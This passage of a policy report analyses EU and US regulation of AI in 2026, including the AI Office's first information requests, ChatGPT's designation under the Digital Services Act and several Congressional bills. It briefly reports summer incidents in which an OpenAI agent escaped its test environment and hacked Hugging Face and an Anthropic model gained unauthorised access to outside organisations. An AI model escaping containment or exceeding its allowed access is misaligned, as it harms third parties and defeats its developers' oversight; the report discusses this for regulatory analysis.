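The AI Office also opened three reporting tools, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Anyone can complain about an AI system that the AI Office supervises. People who work with providers can report possible violations securely, and downstream providers can complain about a model's developer through a separate channel. A parent would have to take a complaint about the homework app to a national authority.

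On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of GPAI models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, had found the AI Office very cooperative until then and thought it now expected companies to be ready. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies.

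The requests followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that providers should get their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026)).

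In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The European Commission confirmed the requests in November in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office had asked about every case in which a model broke out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. Some of the questions came from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement.

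Lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies to such incidents, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". An agent that breaks into another company's computers is acting in the real world, but the phrase normally refers to trials that a company plans, and an escape is unplanned. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model was already on the market when the incident happened. It could also examine whether the incident showed that the developer's risk assessment for its released models was inadequate.

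*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes complaints in October about the AI Office's resources and the slow pace of its enforcement. By early December the AI Office had not announced a fine or restricted any model. Its known requests all concerned models, and it had not publicly used its new powers over a chatbot or a search feature.

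## August 2026: ChatGPT is designated as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot in the DSA's strictest tier. The AI Office could already supervise both ChatGPT and the models behind it under the AI Act. The designation added duties that apply to the deployed service and depend on its number of EU users, but it did not settle how much of ChatGPT those duties cover.

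### The decision and the deadline

Stieffatre's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026) reported that Commissioner Virkkunen had been aiming to finish the designation in the first quarter of the year. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2026, up from 120.4 million in the previous six months. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) compares this with 119 million for Bing and 364 million for Google Search, the only two search engines in the tier before ChatGPT. The companies supply these figures, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing how they were counted.

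The European Commission's public reasoning is very short. Its press release says that ChatGPT responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine. The release doesn't explain which of the three kinds of intermediary service ChatGPT belongs to, or whether it would qualify without web access. In February, a Commission source had told Stieffatre that ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can direct people to a website if they ask. The source added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok.

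Most of the commentary appeared in the first days of September, when the full decision was not public, so commentators argued mainly from the press release. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, Mast (2026) considered the classification defensible but thought its consequences would depend on how the Commission applies it, because ChatGPT works differently from a traditional search engine.

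The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* sets the compliance deadline at four months after notification, "i.e. by January 2027". MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) and Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) gave the end of November, while PPC Land gave the end of December. November cannot be right, because four months from 31 August is the end of December. The exact day depends on when the Commission notified OpenAI.

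ChatGPT already had some DSA duties before the designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission and OpenAI had treated it as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024, and OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* (2025) cites the DSA as its legal basis. According to Olaizola Rosenblat's *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026), OpenAI did not contest the "hybrid service" description. Amazon, by contrast, had challenged its store's designation in court and lost.

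From January, OpenAI has the same risk assessment, audit and data access duties as every other designated service. It must also set up a compliance department independent of its other operations, publish a register of advertisements and offer a recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling. The public will probably have to wait for the first risk assessment, possibly until early 2028, because Article 42 lets a company publish it up to three months after receiving the auditor's report.

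### Why not a platform?

On the same day, the Commission designated Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large online platforms. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that the same label for ChatGPT would have shielded OpenAI from liability. If ChatGPT's conversations counted as hosted content, OpenAI could have claimed the liability exemption for hosts even for the model's answers. Someone ChatGPT falsely accused of a crime might then have had a claim only if OpenAI had ignored a complaint.

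The worry is reasonable, but a designation doesn't decide who is liable. The liability exemption doesn't cover content that a company supplies itself, so designating ChatGPT as a platform would have given OpenAI another argument against liability but would not have made it immune.

The search engine label doesn't completely remove that argument either, because a search engine is also an intermediary service. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini sees only a fine line between compiling other people's content, as a neutral intermediary does, and editorial work.

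Another, simpler explanation for the choice is that most ChatGPT conversations are private, whereas the Commission classified Reddit and Roblox as platforms because their users can share content with the public. The press release doesn't mention liability or custom GPTs, which are the most platform-like part of ChatGPT.

Designating ChatGPT as a search engine rather than an online platform spares OpenAI some duties, including several that protect children. Article 25 of the DSA prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. Article 26 prohibits advertising based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health data. Article 28 requires a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors and prohibits showing them advertisements based on profiling. PPC Land lists Articles 26 and 28 among the advertising rules for the newly designated services, but both articles, like Article 25,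 apply to providers of online platforms, so their wording doesn't cover a search engine that isn't also a platform.

So if the fifteen-year-old who asks about paracetamol uses ChatGPT, the main DSA protection is the general duty in Articles 34 and 35 to assess and reduce risks to minors. That duty can lead to the same safeguards, but it gives OpenAI more say in choosing them.

### Does the designation cover ordinary chat?

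In Politico's view, as summarised by The Next Web, the designation would leave most conversations uncovered. On this view, the DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but perhaps not when they go on to discuss whom to vote for. Before the decision, Joris van Hoboken, a law professor in Brussels quoted by PYMNTS, had said the Commission could either cover only the search function or cover everything the model does and classify ChatGPT as a platform, which would mean much more work for OpenAI.

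The Commission seems to have combined parts of both. It classified the service as a search engine and relied on figures for ChatGPT's search feature, but it named the designated service simply "ChatGPT". Bassini notes this mismatch and regards the scope of the designation as an open question.

Vermeulen and Lemoine make the best argument for covering chat. They suggest that the chat function could be a "related system" of ChatGPT search, in which case Article 34 would require OpenAI to assess it too, and the Commission would not need to designate chat separately.

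The way ChatGPT works supports them. The model decides whether to search the web, and it writes the answer in either case. Suppose two teenagers ask for the right dose of paracetamol, and the model searches the web for one but answers the other from what it learned in training. Both see an answer in the same window, and neither chose whether ChatGPT would search. If the DSA covered only retrieval, OpenAI would have to consider the risks of the first answer but not the second. This would give OpenAI another reason to make the model search less often.

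But "related" must have a limit, or designating one feature would cover everything a company connects to it. Vermeulen and Lemoine themselves mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. In January 2026, the Commission designated WhatsApp because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to followers, which had 51.7 million monthly users in the EU. Being in the same app as Channels doesn't make private messages on WhatsApp a public channel.

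The comparison with WhatsApp is imperfect because its users know whether they are reading a channel or writing to a friend. When ChatGPT uses the web in a conversation, separating the search from the rest of the conversation would be artificial. A conversation with no search at all, such as one in which a teenager confides in the chatbot every evening, is a more doubtful case. The Commission's case against X could help if it clarifies whether Grok is a related system of the social network.

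Even if chat is not a related system, OpenAI can't assess its search feature without examining the model. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that choices about everything from the training data to the ranking of sources affect the quality of the information people receive. They also want the assessment to cover media pluralism, since the sources ChatGPT cites can determine which publishers get visitors.

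### Emotional dependency and fundamental rights

Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament, was one of the main negotiators of the DSA. The Next Web reports that Schaldemose called ChatGPT "much more than a search engine" and said that the DSA's strongest duties do not cover risks from the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency and manipulative or addictive design. Schaldemose asked the Commission to clarify how the existing rules apply to these risks.

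Article 34 of the DSA expressly mentions minors and serious harm to mental well-being, so it covers a dependency that develops over months of chat if chat is part of the service or a related system. If the DSA applies only to retrieval, the dependency is probably not covered, since the harm doesn't come from a search result.

Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, criticises the AI Act's guidance for being "more focused on so-called existential risks than risks to fundamental rights". That fairly describes the four risks that the Code of Practice requires providers to assess, and OpenAI could conclude that dependency on a chatbot is not specific enough to the most capable models to count as another systemic risk. The Next Web sees a gap between the two laws, because a teenager's dependency may be neither a systemic risk under the AI Act nor clearly a search risk under the DSA.

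Leufer still sees the designation as a chance to treat ChatGPT as a product and examine its design. The Commission has already taken this approach with Instagram and Facebook, issuing preliminary findings on their addictive design in July 2026. For a chatbot, the Commission could ask why the model flatters users, or why it suggests another topic when they are about to leave. Bassini thinks the Commission can now require safeguards inside the application, including emergency mechanisms for people at immediate risk. If the Commission takes the broader view of the scope, such safeguards would matter more to the fifteen-year-old than most of what the AI Act requires of OpenAI.

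### A choice without profiling

Article 38 of the DSA requires a designated service that uses a recommender system to offer at least one version that isn't based on profiling. On a social network, this could be a chronological feed, but the equivalent in a chatbot is less obvious.

The first step is to identify which part of ChatGPT, if any, is a recommender system. When ChatGPT searches, an algorithm selects which pages to fetch, use and cite, which looks like a recommendation. But the user sees one finished answer, not a ranked list, and can't easily tell which source influenced it most. When ChatGPT answers without searching, there may be no recommender system.

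In EU data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, for example their health, interests or behaviour. ChatGPT's memory can carry details from one conversation into the next. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that using memory to shape answers should count as profiling, and that letting people switch memory off and use a temporary chat could satisfy Article 38.

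Olaizola Rosenblat concludes that it is unclear how the duty applies to the current conversation. In a single session, a user may mention their job, illness and politics, and later answers will take account of all three. One solution would be to treat what the user says in the session as part of the query. Otherwise, ChatGPT might have to disregard a penicillin allergy the user mentioned two messages earlier, which would be absurd. But the solution is less convincing for a conversation that continues for months, because its history can reveal as much about the user as a stored profile.

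The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the board of Europe's data protection authorities, advise companies to present the options equally, avoid nudging people towards profiling, and stop collecting data for profiling while the non-profiling option is active. This advice is addressed to online platforms, but the same reasoning would apply to a search engine. OpenAI should therefore not hide the memory switch in the settings or keep adding to a user's profile while memory is off.

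Switching memory off could make the fifteen-year-old less safe, because the model may no longer connect the question about tablets with last week's messages about feeling hopeless. Article 38 concerns recommendations and doesn't prohibit OpenAI from monitoring accounts for signs of danger. But OpenAI would need a separate justification under data protection law for keeping a record of those signs, and it could not use that record to personalise ordinary answers.

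### Advertisements that follow the conversation

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European markets on 24 August, a week before the designation. The advertisements appear as "sponsored" cards under the answers for people on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. PPC Land reports that which advertisements a user sees initially depends on the topic of the conversation, the user's general location and the type of device.

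Article 39 requires OpenAI to keep a public register of these advertisements for as long as they run and for a year afterwards. Each entry must include the advertisement's content, the advertiser, the dates it ran, the number of people it reached and, if it targeted particular groups of users, the main parameters for choosing them.

The last item is the difficult one. Advertisers give OpenAI "context hints", which describe the conversations, topics or keywords to which their products may be relevant. A company that sells sleeping pills might ask for its ads to appear beside conversations about insomnia. Olaizola Rosenblat expects OpenAI to argue that these hints need not be in the register because they describe conversations rather than groups of people.

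That argument follows the words of Article 39 but defeats much of its purpose. An advertiser that targets conversations about insomnia is also targeting the group of people who have them. This differs from ordinary search advertising because users tell a chatbot far more than they would type into a search box. Publishing the context hints would show whether companies try to reach people who are discussing an illness or a divorce, without revealing what any particular user wrote. The Commission can issue guidelines on the register, and Olaizola Rosenblat wants the Commission to state that context hints belong there.

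The risk assessment must also cover the advertising system. OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). An auditor could test this by comparing answers to the same prompts on plans with and without advertisements, as long as both use the same model and settings.

### What researchers can ask for

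Approved researchers can request internal data under Article 40(4), and Article 40(12) lets a wider group of researchers use data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface.

Public data is valuable on a social network, where anyone can read millions of posts. ChatGPT has little comparable material beyond public custom GPTs. Researchers can send it their own prompts, but they can't learn from the answers what other people ask or how ChatGPT responds to those people.

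Most useful research will therefore depend on requests for internal data. A researcher could ask how often ChatGPT searches the web when someone has a medical question, which news sites it cites, or how often it refers distressed users to a helpline. OpenAI could answer many such questions with totals. A study of emotional dependency would be harder because it would need long conversations that contain some of the most private things people write. Removing names would not protect people whose conversations identified them in other ways.

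The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to investigate whether AI Overviews in Google Search take visitors away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. The procedure has started slowly elsewhere. By the end of 2025, the German authority had received eight applications under Article 40, and the applicants had withdrawn six of them. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, will decide on requests for ChatGPT's data because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin.

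### Duties under two laws

Lawyers and the trade press expect OpenAI to do some compliance work twice. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* warns that the DSA's duties "do not map neatly onto the AI Act framework", and that companies will have to work out where the two laws agree and where they may conflict. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* gives the example of a single answer about public affairs, which could raise questions about transparency under the AI Act and about election misinformation under the DSA.

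The overlap between the two assessments is fairly small. OpenAI might test how a new model responds to people who mention suicide and use the results in both. It would still need separate work on biological weapons for the AI Act and on access to news for the DSA. The designation might save OpenAI some effort, because the presumption in recital 118 of the AI Act can now apply to the models inside ChatGPT.

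Timing may be a bigger problem than duplication. Slaughter and May point out that generative AI products change faster than the services the DSA was written for. The DSA's duty to assess critical new functions before launch would probably cover a new kind of memory or a feature for teenagers. Replacing the model behind ChatGPT may change every answer, but it is less clear whether that counts as a new function. The AI Act covers the new model but not necessarily its effect on ChatGPT, so OpenAI would be wise to assess major replacements under both laws.

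Companies that use OpenAI's API don't acquire these duties. PYMNTS expects they may still face new contract terms, more logging and restrictions on some uses as a result of the designation. The homework app might therefore face stricter conditions from OpenAI, but it would not have to assess systemic risks or pay for an audit.

### Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI and Claude

The Commission's list of 31 August contained three very large online search engines: Google Search, Bing and ChatGPT. No other chatbot was on it in its own right, though some are part of a designated service. At that date, the main assistants and AI search features stood as follows:

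| Product | Position under the DSA | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews in Google Search | Inside a designated search engine | How far Google must assess the model as well as the feature |
| Gemini app | Not designated | Whether it is a search engine of its own or a system related to Google Search |
| Copilot in Bing | Inside a designated search engine | What the duties require, since the Commission's 2024 requests led to no ruling |
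| Copilot app | Not designated | Whether it is separate from Bing |
| Meta AI in Facebook and Instagram | Inside designated platforms | Whether private chats with the assistant are covered |
| Meta AI in WhatsApp | Inside an app designated because of Channels | Whether the assistant is related to Channels at all |
| Meta AI app | Not designated | Whether it is a search engine, and how many people in the EU use it |
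| Claude | Not designated | How many people in the EU see its web search results |

The Commission's reasoning on ChatGPT applies to any assistant that searches the web. Burges Salmon describes this as a functional test, based on what a service does, not what the company calls it. If Gemini and Claude are search engines under this test, Google and Anthropic must publish each assistant's average monthly users in the EU at least every six months, even if the figures are far below the 45 million threshold for designation. The Commission can then designate an assistant that reaches the threshold without first deciding what a chatbot is.

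Until it does so, the same model can have different duties at the same company. Google must assess the risks of a Gemini model that writes AI Overviews and give approved researchers data about them. If someone asks the same question in the Gemini app, and the app also searches the web, neither duty clearly applies. Vermeulen and Lemoine's argument about related systems could help close this gap, because the app relies on Google's search technology. But it would be a larger step than treating chat as part of ChatGPT, because the app is a separate product that people can use without opening Google Search.

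Meta AI is built into designated services, but that doesn't settle every question about its legal duties. In Facebook, it is part of a platform whose systemic risks Meta must assess, as X must for Grok. WhatsApp was designated because of its Channels feature, and people can chat privately with Meta AI there without ever looking at Channels. The connection between those chats and Channels is much weaker than the one between chat and search in ChatGPT.

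A developer may want its chatbot to count as a search engine so that it can get search data from Google. The Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law on the power of the largest technology companies, allows the Commission to make Google share this data with rivals. Search Engine Journal reports that under a decision of July 2026, chatbots with search functions can qualify for the data if they meet that law's definition of a search engine. The definition is almost the same as the DSA's, so a developer that asked for the data would find it hard to deny that its chatbot was a search engine under the DSA. Search engine status could also lead to further duties towards competitors and business users under the Digital Markets Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the Commission might one day designate OpenAI as a "gatekeeper", which would bring these duties, but OpenAI would first have to meet a stricter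 test than the DSA's user threshold.

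## Autumn 2026: what the bills in Congress would attach duties to

The Commission designated ChatGPT under a law about services, but members of Congress worked that autumn mainly on legislation about models and the companies that develop them. The three most serious proposals were Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. None had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then.

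The federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). Binding rules for frontier developers come from state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A federal law could add to these or replace them.

### From one long draft to three proposals

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released on 4 June. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, explains that the draft mainly targeted developers of frontier models, and that the requirements for those developers would not apply to most companies that only use AI.

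On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, with four cosponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the two are still in talks, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

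Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and draft text on 2 December. Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues describe these differences:

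| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before a model's release | Tests before internal or external deployment, and government safety standards |
| Evaluator | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the company |
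| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Hashim and colleagues regard the MONITOR Act's licensing system as a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach, so the Act would mostly give existing practice a legal basis. They also report that the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

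### Which companies the bills would cover

The July version of the FRONTIER Act combined thresholds for computation, revenue and expenditure (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The expenditure threshold resembles the spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. It would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which SB 53 does not treat as a large developer.

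Under the July bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds by rule, releasing companies from the law, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If dangerous abilities became cheaper to develop, the regulator might therefore need Congress to extend the law to more companies. The European Commission, by contrast, can add models below its threshold.

These rules would put no duties on a company that only uses somebody else's model, such as the homework app's maker or a search company that trained no frontier models of its own. This follows from the bills' purpose of preventing catastrophes, but the fifteen-year-old who asks about paracetamol would still depend on state law and on the app company's own care.

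### A model that moves from an API to a search engine

If a developer releases a frontier model through its API in March and builds the same model into its search engine in September, how many times would somebody review it?

Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would need approval before March. Because the approval is for the model, adding it to the search engine probably wouldn't require another. The evaluators would have examined a model that businesses were going to use, but six months later it would be answering questions from millions of people using the search engine. If the law allowed it, the regulator could attach conditions to its approval, such as a duty to report new channels.

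The SAFE AI Act would require a test before "internal or external deployment", so there might be one review when employees started using the model and another before the API release. The search engine would need a third only if "deployment" means each new product, rather than the first time outsiders get the model. The legal trigger matters less than under the other bills, because government evaluators inside the company might see the search product before its launch. It would still be better to write the duty into the Act, since busy evaluators will give priority to the tests the law requires.

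Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that released a model and later put it in a search engine would need one transparency report or two, depending on a regulator's criteria. The July version required a report when a company released a new model, and an unchanged model in a search engine isn't new. But the Under Secretary would also have had 180 days to write criteria for "substantial" modifications of a model. If those criteria included connecting a model to the web, the search engine could require a second report. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave this definition to the developer, so even an imperfect federal rule would be an improvement.

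The July bill would also have had licensed organisations check the developer as a whole company. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* counts this among the bill's advantages. That check would eventually cover the search engine, whichever channel came first, though possibly months after the launch.

All these answers assume that the developer owns the search engine. If the developer sells the model to a separate search company, the review may be over before that company has written its instructions for the model or chosen its filters. The search company would have no review duty of its own, even though it controls most of the safeguards that would need review.

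Two other proposals would treat the example differently. In October 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were promoting the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a compulsory Department of Energy testing programme for developers whose systems exceed a computation threshold, which the bill set at 10^26 operations. Models would be tested before they reached the market, so the model in the example would be reviewed once, before its API release. A distilled model trained with computation below that threshold would not be reviewed.

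The other proposal is a draft that Anthropic has been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main provisions, under which independent evaluators would "periodically" assess a laboratory and its frontier models. Because this schedule is not tied to a release, the model might be reviewed twice between March and September, or be in both the API and the search engine before an evaluator had looked at it.

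### Who should do the evaluating

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act think private evaluators can adapt faster than a government agency. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the non-profit Fathom, argued for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Competition could produce better tests, but it could also reward lenient evaluators. A developer that can choose its evaluator can engage in something close to regulatory arbitrage without changing its product.

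Licensing would limit this, because the Under Secretary could refuse or withdraw a licence. Anthropic's draft would require evaluators only to register with the Commerce Department. The laboratories could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator might still hope that a favourable report would win it the next contract.

The SAFE AI Act avoids the conflict of interest by using government staff. It would need enough people to work inside every frontier company, with the skill to test the most advanced models. The evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office had 36 people when the Office's powers over models began. The FRONTIER Act would need fewer staff, but *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it does too little to set up the office that has to write the rules and license the evaluators.

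### When the government could stop a model

The July version of the FRONTIER Act let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, including one the developer used only internally. The power to restrict is useful when a model is offered through several channels. Suspending the model would shut down the chatbot, the search feature and every app that calls the API, so the homework app might stop working because of a danger unrelated to homework. A restriction could close the API to unidentified customers and leave the rest running.

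Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of this kind would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

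An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticizes the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it arguably makes a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. The word "imminent" supports this criticism because hardly anybody has used a model before its release, so the government would have to show from test results alone that a disaster was close at hand.

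In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to remain technically able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. This is fairly easy for a chatbot or an API that runs on the developer's servers. It is harder if a search company runs its own copy of the model, and practically impossible once anyone can download the weights. Although the duty looks the same in every channel, it would therefore favour those in which the developer keeps control.

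The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because it would also regulate how fast models improve. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, could require a company to limit the growth of a model's capabilities or the resources used in development. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. These duties would apply whether or not the company released the model, and regardless of the channel it used.

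They consider timing the draft's main weakness. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, developers would not have most of these duties until July 2028.

### Liability for what a model does

The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The obvious example is an agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers, as an OpenAI agent did in the summer of 2026.

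This liability could extend to models offered through an API. Suppose a bookkeeping company builds an agent on a frontier model, and the agent deletes a supplier's records. The developer might have to pay, although the bookkeeping company wrote the instructions and gave the agent access. This would give the developer a strong reason to find out what its customers are doing, even if it now prefers not to know. It might also refuse small customers or charge them more. The developer's liability would depend largely on how a court divided the blame, and on whether "unintended" referred to the developer's intentions or the customer's.

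The rule would probably not help the fifteen-year-old, who is the model's user rather than a third party. A careless answer about paracetamol is also hardly an action against anyone.

PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the July version of the FRONTIER Act, reports that licensed evaluators would have broad immunity from lawsuits over harms they had assessed, with a narrow exception for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. An evaluator that missed a danger would therefore face little legal risk. The bill also exempted assessment reports submitted to the government from freedom of information requests. Both rules may make evaluators and companies more candid with the regulator, but they leave outsiders few ways to discover that an assessment was poor.

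### Bills about chatbots and other products

Some federal bills would attach duties to the product instead. The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, covers anyone who owns, operates or makes available an AI chatbot. As introduced, it would require user accounts, age verification and regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human, and it would ban AI companions for minors.

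These duties apply to the app company, whoever trained the model. If the homework app were designed to behave like a friend, the company could not offer it to the fifteen-year-old. That ban is much stricter than California's SB 243, which lets minors use companion chatbots with safeguards. If the app were only a tutor, the company would still have to check ages. A developer that only supplied the API would have few duties, if any.

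The bill could change search engines more than its sponsors intended. A conversational search mode appears to meet this definition of a chatbot, so people who now search without signing in might need an account and proof of age. That would protect some children, but every adult user would lose some privacy, and the search company would hold more sensitive data.

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. A developer could be liable for a defective design or a missing warning. A company that deployed the system could be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately used it in a way the developer had not intended.

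For a model offered through several channels, this has a clear advantage over a duty tied to one of them. The developer of a model that readily encouraged self-harm might be liable whether the teenager used its chatbot or the homework app. A court would not first have to decide whether the developer was a component supplier, as it did for Google in *Garcia*. But liability applies only after somebody has been hurt, and the family would still have to show whether the model or the app's instructions had caused the harm.

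Other bills prohibit particular uses of AI. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act, which would ban using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud. Such a ban would apply however the model is offered, but it would place a duty only on the fraudster, not on the company whose model wrote the message.

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a broader duty to design safe AI products (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). What such a duty of care requires could vary with the channel. It might be reasonable to sell businesses an API with few filters and unreasonable to offer the same thing to teenagers. But companies would have to wait for regulators or courts to decide what counts as reasonable, and that uncertainty would be hardest on small app companies.

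The product bills have made limited progress, and neither the GUARD Act nor the AI LEAD Act appears to have become law by early December 2026. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in mid-September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation. Two days later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

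### Would federal law replace state law?

Federal law can override state law, which American lawyers call preemption. Nothing in the 2026 proposals changed as much as their position on this.

The Great American AI Act would have overridden a good deal of state law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that several state laws on developers might not survive it, but that laws on companion chatbots would, because the override did not apply once a model had been deployed. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because its override was so broad.

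The July version of the FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to new state laws on three subjects: transparency about frontier models, third-party audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how companies deploy and use AI. A state could easily have tested this division between model-level and deployment-level duties by allowing companion chatbots to run only on models that an outside auditor had approved. That law would have placed the duty on the app company, but every developer that wanted to sell to such companies would have needed an audit. If a state had tightened an existing developer law, somebody would also have had to decide whether the amendment counted as a new law.

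The three main proposals from December would leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy wants Utah and other states to have room to set their own safeguards.

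This removes the need to decide which state laws concern the model and which concern its deployment. But a developer could owe reports on the same incident to California, New York and the Commerce Department, each with a different deadline. Companies can fairly complain about this duplication. Congress could reduce it without abolishing the state duties, by letting one report satisfy several authorities.

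Some proposals would still override state law. Anthropic's draft would displace some state laws, as Bot Mutiny notes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate negotiators' September draft combined its duty of care and a power to block models with an override of state AI laws. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October some Democrats feared Republicans would push through a bill of their choosing in the final weeks of the session. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which makes a broad override less likely, but any bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to overcome a veto.

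## December 2026: the same model compared across channels, and the gaps that remain

The bills in Congress may never pass, but the EU and state rules already apply or will within weeks. An invented example shows how these rules fit together.

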